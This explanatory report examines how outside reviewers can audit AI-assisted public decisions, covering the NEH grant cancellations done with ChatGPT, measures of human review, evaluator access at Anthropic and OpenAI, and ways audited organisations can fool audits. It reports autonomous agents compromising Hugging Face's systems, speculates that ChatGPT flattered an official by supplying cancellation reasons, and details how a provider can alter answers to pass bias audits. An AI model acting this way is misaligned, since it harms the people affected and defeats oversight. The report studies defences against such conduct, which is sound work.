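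Some evidence was lost when messages that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had sent on Signal, a messaging app, were deleted. ACLS alleges that they deliberately set the app to delete messages automatically. Fox testified that they used it to coordinate and did the real work by email and on government phones. The deleted messages might have confirmed or contradicted his account. McMahon criticised the government's handling of records but refused to impose sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that the officials meant to deprive them of evidence.

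The exhibits also can't show whether ChatGPT would give the same answers again. McMahon's opinion refers to the tool only as ChatGPT, but a rerun would need the exact version and settings from March 2025. Some evidence suggests the answers were unstable. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating and ventilation equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two of them. The grants' descriptions differed, so this doesn't prove that the answers were arbitrary, but it is hard to see a rule that would separate the flagged grants from the others.

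According to the exhibit list, Fox also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", but two of the answers that McMahon quotes contain those phrases. Either ChatGPT ignored the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt, and a rerun would have to settle which.

McMahon speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. A researcher could also test this by rerunning the descriptions, first each in a fresh conversation and then all in one long one, and comparing the share of yes answers. The result would be better evidence than speculation, but it would only suggest what happened in 2025, because the researcher would probably be using a different model.

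A controlled rerun could also isolate the influence of race. ChatGPT said yes to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no to a project for veterans in West Texas. McMahon took this as evidence that ethnicity explained the different answers. The inference is reasonable, but the projects also differed in other ways. Rerunning the first description with only the words "Chinese American" removed would better show whether ethnicity affected the answer.

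Even a perfect rerun would explain only ChatGPT's answers. About 1,477 grants appeared on DOGE's cancellation lists, including some 420 that were cancelled without a DEI mark. Adam Wolfson, an NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh came to target any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. Cavanaugh confirmed that a DEI grant could not be on the list to keep. The owner of a flagged grant therefore knows that the mark was enough to get it cancelled, but cannot tell whether it would have survived without the mark.

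*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The need is widespread, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. A dossier would have preserved the model version needed for a rerun. But an official who pastes text into a chatbot may not think of the chatbot as a system that needs a dossier.

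### Measuring human review

If the council claims that an official reviews every refusal, a signature or a click on "refuse" is weak evidence of this, as McDonald's typed name shows. ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time, and ensure they are independent. An outside reviewer can use such records, but each measure can mislead.

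**Override rates.** The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that officials reject. It depends on three things: how often the model is wrong (*e*), the share of its mistakes that officials catch (*c*), and the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly reject (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One number can't reveal three unknowns. In the invented offices below, officials never reject a correct recommendation, so *f* is zero.

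| Per 1,000 claims | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the model | 10 | 100 |
| Mistakes that officials catch | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement with the model | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 2 | 92 |

An office with a good model and attentive officials can have the same override rate as one with a poor model and officials who hardly look, so the rate alone doesn't show whether human review is real. A target for overrides would make this worse, because officials could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. The reasons in the log help because they let an outsider check whether an override rested on something in the file, such as a letter that the summary had left out.

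Very short times per case can disprove a claim of careful review. The official refused Ms Hale's claim four minutes after opening her summary, too soon to have read six months of bank statements. At the NEH, reading 1,162 descriptions for five minutes each would have taken one person 97 hours, not counting any time spent on the applications themselves. Long times are much weaker evidence, because an official may leave a file on the screen during lunch, and if managers set a minimum time, staff can simply wait for it to pass. An experienced official may also settle an easy claim properly in a minute, so a reviewer should compare cases of similar length and difficulty.

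If the operator keeps the AI's original text, as police departments using Draft One now can, changes to it show that someone worked on it. But an official can correct the punctuation and miss a false statement, and a good summary may need no changes. Fox's verbatim copying was damaging mainly because so many of the explanations made no sense. Edits to facts that affect the outcome are the most informative, and a reviewer can count those separately.

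In a **random audit**, an independent person decides a random sample of cases again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision. An audit of 50 decisions would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error in Office B, and about a 10% chance in Office A.

A good audit result shows that the decisions are sound, but not that anyone reviewed them. If a model made only two mistakes in 1,000 claims and the officials approved everything unread, the office would do as well as Office A. Its claim of human review would still be false, and its officials would not catch the additional mistakes if a new version of the model were worse. Audits also work poorly where competent people disagree about the right answer.

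The lawyers who questioned McDonald did something like an audit when they showed him entries from the final spreadsheet. He rejected several of ChatGPT's explanations, and said that one, for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, mischaracterised the grant. His answers showed that a knowledgeable reader could spot the mistakes quickly. But the lawyers had picked the examples, so his answers could not show how common such mistakes were.

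The most direct test of officials' attention is to give them some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. The ICO suggests a similar optional check on whether reviewers' input is meaningful, which it calls "mystery shopping", using deliberately misleading information. With 20 planted errors, Office A's officials would catch about 16 and Office B's one or two, so even this small test would distinguish offices whose override rates look the same.

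The benefit office could test its officials with invented claims whose summaries leave out an important letter, as Ms Hale's did. It should stop any resulting letters from going out and never put a false summary in a real tenant's file. The errors must resemble the model's own, because officials who notice an absurd income figure may still miss an omitted letter. Staff may also learn to recognise the test claims, or read more carefully when they expect them. Catching an obvious omission also doesn't show that an official would resist a persuasive but misleading summary.

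All these measures depend on officials being able to act on the mistakes they spot. McDonald spotted several, but DOGE overruled him and the grants were cancelled anyway. A log of final decisions would have shown no override, just as if he had agreed. His objection survived because he had put it in an email. The ICO asks that reviewers be able to influence senior decisions, and an outsider can test this only if the operator records each objection, who answered it and what happened next.

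## What access and independence an outside reviewer needs

All the checks described so far depend on something that the council or its provider holds, so a reviewer's access limits what they can discover. Ms Hale's lawyer needs the March version of the model to rerun her claim, and a regulator needs access to the council's systems to plant errors among the officials' cases. Independence affects whether a reviewer investigates matters that could embarrass the council and reports what they find. The findings are also of little use to the public if the council can stop the reviewer publishing them.

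### The access ladder

Access runs from papers that anyone can read to conversations that only insiders normally hear.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | A claim that becomes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The council's procedure, its statistics and the provider's description of the model | The procedure requires an official to open the claimant's documents |
| Queries to the system | Permission to submit invented claims and see the answers | The model does not count a documented loan as income |
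| Case records | Real files, access logs and outcomes | An official opened Ms Hale's bank statements before refusing her |
| Model internals | Weights, earlier versions, training records and test results | The provider never penalised the model for mentioning nationality |
| Staff and internal decisions | Interviews, emails and minutes | Officials are free to overrule the model |

Queries should go through the council's own installation, because the fault may lie in the council's instructions and not in the model.

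A reviewer with a high level of access, such as access to a model's weights, can still miss evidence available at a lower level. For example, the case record can show that a scanner dropped the brother's letter, which the weights can't reveal. Similarly, only emails and sworn testimony showed who had really decided to cancel the humanities grants.

Reviewers also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators of advanced models often get too little time, limited information and limited access to the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

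An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 ran into all three limits. In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material led them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

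### Evidence in the supplier's hands

The council owes Ms Hale an explanation, but the provider holds much of the evidence. If she asks why the summary left out her brother's letter, the council may not know. The provider knows which version ran and what its own tests found, and may have the only copy of the prompt. It has no contract with Ms Hale and usually no reason to answer her. The police in Frederick, Colorado, depended on Axon in the same way.

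The council can fix this most easily before it signs the contract. The contract could require the provider to keep prompts and outputs until the time for appeals has passed, announce each version change, and answer an outside reviewer's questions directly. A small council may lack the bargaining power to get these terms on its own, so councils would do better to negotiate together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

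### Criteria of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who chooses the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Who can dismiss the reviewer or withdraw access?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who controls publication?

If the council hires and pays a consultancy, gives it 50 files and can shelve its report, the consultancy lacks both the access and the independence it needs, even if its staff are scrupulous. A regulator with its own budget and a legal power to demand records has both. Most arrangements fall somewhere between the two.

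The question of who pays the reviewer gets the most attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is funding an evaluation of itself by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such work, what evaluators should see, or how they should report their findings.

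A company's power to withdraw access can influence a reviewer who takes no money. METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses and says it is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it access to models and free use of them. Even so, METR and Redwood disclosed that their drafting and redaction of the Hugging Face report were influenced by a fear of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this worry, but readers can't tell how much it softened the report.

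### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors get | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
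| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
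| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Higher levels also require more independence. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

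The levels are meant for companies whose general-purpose systems are within about a year of the state of the art, and the audits cover risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models. An AAL-2 audit of the council's provider could confirm that the company deploys the same model the auditors examined. It would not establish whether the council passed on the brother's letter or whether an official read it, so the council could not properly cite its provider's AAL as assurance about its own refusals.

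The underlying idea still applies to the benefit office, where a reviewer should report which findings rest on direct evidence and which on the council's statements. No council would spend $300,000 to examine a model that summarises benefit claims, but one audit of the provider could serve all its customers. Each council would then need only a much cheaper review of its own files.

### METR at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI

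In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic (October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Scope | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | A separate agreed topic for each assessor |
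| Redaction | Narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Delay | None in the reported terms | OpenAI can ask for one |

Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

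Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or internal workings of AI models. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward and penalty). Apollo has six people on site for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own tests are. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

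OpenAI restricts contact with staff much more than Anthropic does. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

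The publication terms also vary among the four. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they may publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses a larger restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about such models. Its unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, which is useful because readers can see what access the company refused.

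On these criteria, METR's position at Anthropic is clearly the stronger of the two, particularly in its scope and its contact with staff. Both arrangements are weak on who chooses the reviewer and who can dismiss it. The companies picked their reviewers, and the White House accord under which they promised independent evaluation doesn't specify how that evaluation should work.

A separate METR assessment, for which Anthropic had a broader right of redaction, shows how redaction can limit what readers are able to check. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses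 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

Neither arrangement would help Ms Hale directly. METR has no access to customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's assessors are studying models and tests, not customers' decisions. Even if her council used a model from one of these companies, somebody else would have to examine her file.

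### New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

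The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

For example, if a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

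A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool makes sound decisions. In a similar audit, the model used by Ms Hale's council could score 1.0 for every group even if it wrongly counted everyone's loans as income.

The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They found that auditors struggled to get data and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

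Few employers have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

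The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in the law's first two years. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the right department.

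Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing a law like this, because rejected applicants who received no notice don't know they have grounds to complain. A compulsory register of tools, including those that employers consider exempt, would give the city a list to check against. The city would also need inspections to find employers that failed to register.

### Early testing of a wider assurance process

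Local Law 144 measures one outcome and largely ignores how an organisation builds and uses its tool. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process to cover both. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life;
- a set of interview questions for each group involved;
- a grid for rating the system against good practice;
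- a template for the final report, which borrows from business accounting.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems and interviewed experts about its design. One system tags business documents for a large private firm. The other helps a public agency allocate housing resources, which makes it one of the closest tested parallels to Ms Hale's case. The researchers report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system.

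Two trials by the people who designed the process can show that it is workable, but not how many problems it misses. A process that relies on interviews also needs case records. A manager at the benefit office might sincerely say that officials read claimants' documents, and only the access log would show that they don't.

### The case for limits, and how to meet it

Companies have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. Reviewers who learn how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival. Some details, such as how to get past a safeguard, would help criminals. Case files contain private information about people who never agreed to have it inspected.

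Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave another reason for the redactions to METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was speeding up the company's research would show others how to go faster, and so worsen the risk that METR was warning about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which motive is behind the redactions.

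Most of these concerns are better reasons to control how reviewers handle information than to keep them from seeing it. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it under a codename. The METR team at Anthropic keeps its work confidential even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. If reviewers only need to know which model ran, a zero-knowledge proof can establish that without revealing the weights.

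Some controls would damage the review itself. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Employees are less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator in front of a company observer. The ban is easier to defend, but it would leave some companies without good reviewers because few people have the necessary expertise.

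Redactions are easier to trust when someone outside the company can check them. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose sending the unredacted report to an oversight body that can also inspect the audit. A committee of the company's own foundation, like the one that will receive Transluce's report, is a weaker substitute because it belongs to the organisation under review.

A benefit office has fewer secrets than an AI company, and its main concern is claimants' privacy. Ms Hale's lawyer can see her whole file with her consent. The regulator can read complete files on the council's premises and take away only its notes. The researcher can work with records after the council has removed names, addresses and account numbers. Unusual payments can still identify someone, so the researcher should also agree in writing not to try to identify anyone.

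## Whether the audited organisation can distort the audit

A reviewer with good access can still be misled if the organisation knows which evidence the reviewer will look at. Jeff Horwitz reported such a case in December 2025, based on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. His story is collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam adverts on the two platforms, including fake celebrity endorsements. They searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the adverts it carries, to judge how well the company was tackling the scams.

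Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam adverts in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such adverts a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the fall. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, though it may have had other reasons. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere.

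Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removes the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that staff check the library regularly because fewer scam adverts there means fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had halved in a year.

The deletions protected some people, but they also made the search results a poor guide to how many scams remained outside those searches. Suppose that 1,000 scam adverts are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 100 of them. If the company deletes those 100, the searches will find none, although 900 are still running. Stone's inference holds only if Meta was removing scams just as thoroughly where regulators were not searching.

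### What one source of answers can certify

The same problem arises when a regulator tests an AI system for bias and the organisation can recognise the regulator's questions. A common measure of bias is the *demographic parity gap*:

parity gap = share of one group that gets a favourable decision − share of the other group that does

Suppose a regulator sends Ms Hale's council 200 test claims from disabled tenants and 200 from other tenants. The council's system approves 110 of the claims from disabled tenants (55%) and 122 of the others (61%), a gap of 6 percentage points. The regulator set a tolerance in advance, say 5 percentage points, so the council fails.

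Two other councils could give the regulator the same answers even though only one treats the groups alike. That council answers truthfully, while the other gives the answers that an even-handed system would have given. The regulator must reach the same verdict on both, and more questions through the same channel won't separate them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a formal version of this result in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. When the platform controls the only source of answers, the audit certifies the interface that gave them, not the system that serves the public.

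The limit applies when the organisation can tell audit questions from ordinary ones. It often can, because platforms tend to answer regulators through a dedicated audit interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the 2024 European elections, when researchers found large discrepancies between the data interface TikTok offered them and what its users saw. The researchers could find these discrepancies only because they had both sources to compare. A software fault can also cause such a discrepancy, so finding one is a reason to investigate but does not prove deceit.

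An organisation can also satisfy a measure without tampering with any answer. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) analyses platforms that know an audit's scoring rule and pass mark and carry differently worded versions of equally harmful content. If the rule scores some versions lower than others, a platform's score can improve while the harm stays the same. The defence is a measure that treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a regulator of the benefit office should count every claim that ends without payment, whether the council recorded it as refused, withdrawn or closed.

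### Canaries and the two changed answers

Very few altered answers are enough to change a verdict. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum:

changed answers ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit set

The disparity in the council example exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. With 200 claims in each group, the council could hide this excess by changing two of the 400 answers. Small groups make this easier. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from disabled tenants, one changed answer would be enough.

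A regulator can look for changed answers with *canaries*, which are test cases whose true answers it already knows. It might submit an invented claim through the ordinary application form, note the decision, and include the same claim in the audit a month later. If the system approves the claim in the audit after refusing it in ordinary use, something has changed. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is

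1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

where *m* is the number of changed answers, *n* the size of the audit set and *k* the number of canaries. The remaining term, *q*, is the canaries' effectiveness, meaning the chance that the organisation fails to recognise one. With two changes in 400 answers and five canaries at an effectiveness of 0.8, the chance is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. For a 95% chance the regulator would need about 750 canaries, more than the whole audit set.

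The formula treats a single mismatch as proof of manipulation, which is reasonable for a program that always gives the same answer to the same claim. A language model may give different answers, so the regulator would have to submit each canary several times beforehand and use only those that always got the same answer.

### Hiding which cases count

Since adding canaries is expensive, Godinot and colleagues try to force a dishonest organisation to change more answers. Their method keeps the audited cases secret. At the benefit office it would work like this:

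1. The regulator and the council agree on a large *candidate set* of claims, say 2,000, that resembles the claims the office really receives.
2. The council's system decides all 2,000. The council commits to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The regulator secretly draws 400 claims at random as its audit set and includes a few canaries.
4. It retrieves the answers to those claims, and no others, without revealing which ones it has retrieved.
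5. It calculates the parity gap and checks the canaries.

The fourth step uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. In simplified form, the regulator sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 for the claim it wants and a 0 for every other claim. The council's computer multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results without decrypting anything. Every product is zero except the one for the claim the regulator wants, so the encrypted total is the answer to that claim, and only the regulator can decrypt it. The version Godinot and colleagues use also lets the regulator confirm that the answers come from the database the council committed to.

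Once the preparation was done, each retrieval from a 128-kibibyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data. At that rate, an audit of 400 claims would take less than half a second and use about 3 megabytes. The council doesn't have to alter its model, and the regulator learns no more about the model than it would from an ordinary audit of the same size.

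For a single audit, a simpler procedure would give much of the same protection. The council could publish a separate commitment to each of its 2,000 answers before the regulator names the 400 it wants opened, when it would be too late to change them. With private retrieval, the council also never learns which cases the regulator chose, so the regulator can reuse its canaries next year.

### How much the hidden audit gains

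In the ordinary audit, a dishonest council knows which 400 answers matter. In the hidden audit it has to change answers across all 2,000 and hope that the regulator's random sample looks fair. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes would make it pass with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

changes = (true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

Here *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the audit set and *N*ₘᵢₙ its size in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. For a 95% chance of passing, *δ* is 0.05. With 200 audited claims and 1,000 candidates in each group, the margin is √(2 × 4.38 / 200), or about 0.209. To hide 0.01 of disparity, the council would change (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or about 220. Five canaries at the same effectiveness would catch this manipulation about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary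 audit.

The comparison overstates the method's performance in several ways. One is that the theorem gives a number of changes sufficient for a 95% chance of passing, whereas a regulator wants to know how many are necessary. The formula uses a cautious inequality that holds for any data. A tighter version in the paper's appendix, which accounts for the audit set being a fifth of the candidates, lowers the number to about 198 and the detection rate to 34%. The usual bell-curve approximation for sampling error lowers them much further, to about 84 changes and a detection rate of 16%.

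Nearly all of the gain also comes from assuming that the council insists on being almost certain to pass. Without the safety margin, the council can hide 0.01 of disparity by changing ten of 2,000 answers, which is the same proportion as two in 400, and the canaries detect it just as rarely.

| Audit | Council's chance of passing | Changed answers | Chance that five canaries catch a change |
|---|---|---|---|
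| Ordinary | Certain | 2 of 400 | 2% |
| Hidden | About even | 10 of 2,000 | 2% |
| Hidden, bell-curve approximation | 95% | About 84 of 2,000 | 16% |
| Hidden, tighter bound | 95% | 198 of 2,000 | 34% |
| Hidden, main theorem | 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |

The second row still favours the regulator. The council could be sure of passing the ordinary audit, but here it has about an even chance of failing on the parity gap alone. Losing that certainty may deter a dishonest organisation more than the canaries do.

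The theorem also does not cover the example's tolerance of 0.05. To keep a safety margin of 0.209 below that tolerance, the council would need a parity gap below zero, which is impossible because the formula takes the gap's absolute value. The figure of 220 changes therefore applies only if the tolerance is above about 0.21. At that tolerance, a system could approve 71% of one group and 50% of the other, which few regulators would accept.

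At a tolerance of 0.05, the audit set is too small. By the same bell-curve approximation, a council with no gap among the 2,000 candidates would fail about a quarter of the time because of an unlucky draw, and the council with a gap of 0.06 would pass about 40% of the time without changing any answers. The regulator would have to retrieve roughly 870 of the 2,000 answers for a council with no gap to pass 95% of the time.

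### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to three public datasets: credit-card customers and whether they defaulted, US criminal defendants and whether they reoffended (COMPAS), and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech (HateDay). For each dataset, they trained a model, measured its parity gap on a candidate set and used half of that set for the audit. They set the tolerance at half the gap, so a dishonest provider would have to hide the other half. The last two columns assume 50 canaries.

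| Dataset and grouping | Smaller group's share | Gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary | Caught, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 18% | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 46% | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 37% | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
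| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The set-up guarantees that the hidden audit will appear to nearly double the detection rate almost everywhere. In all seven cases the tolerance is too small for the theorem to apply, so the researchers assumed that the provider would close the whole gap in the hidden audit, whereas it closes only half in the ordinary one. Closing twice as much of the gap means changing twice as many answers, which roughly doubles the chance of hitting a canary when the share of changed answers is small. Nobody in the experiments played a dishonest provider, and the researchers calculated the detection rates by putting the numbers of changes into the canary formula.

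The HateDay result is the most worrying for regulators. The smaller language group makes up 8% of the posts and the gap is under one percentage point, so hiding half the gap takes few changes. Even with a hidden audit set and 50 canaries, the regulator would miss the manipulation 97% of the time. It would need about 1,200 canaries for an even chance of catching it. A benefit office in a town with a small ethnic minority would pose the same difficulty. Godinot and colleagues recommend including more of the smaller group in the candidate set and balancing the groups better in the audit set. Both help, but somebody has to find or write realistic claims for the smaller group.

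The method also can't show that the council treats the candidate claims as it treats real ones, because the council knows all 2,000 candidates. If it answers them more carefully than real claims, only the canaries can reveal the difference.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

Regulators can also judge whether a system's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. If nobody has altered its answers, a reasonably good system should get most of these cases right. If the answers look fair but contain too many mistakes, the auditor suspects that somebody altered them to hide unfairness.

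The correct answers have to stay private. The researchers prove that if the platform knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset would therefore give a regulator no protection against a determined platform. Even private data lose their value once the platform has seen which cases the auditor uses, which is another reason to combine this method with private retrieval.

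In tests on US census data and photographs of celebrities, platforms could still conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Models made mistakes in about 10% to 20% of cases even without manipulation, so altered answers could pass as ordinary errors. Raising the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the concealment only for an easy task, deciding whether the person in a photograph was smiling. For the harder tasks, some concealment remained possible even in the largest audits.

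The method should therefore suit parts of a benefit decision that have clear right answers, such as adding up wages. It is less useful for judging whether the brother's letter is credible, because competent officials would disagree with one another about as often as with an altered answer.

### Comparing two sources

Another defence is to compare the audit answers with decisions the organisation gave other people. For the benefit office, these could be decision letters that claimants have passed to a tenants' advice charity. The regulator submits the same claims through the audit channel and counts the mismatches. If the council refused Ms Hale's claim in its letter but approves it through the audit channel, it has to explain why.

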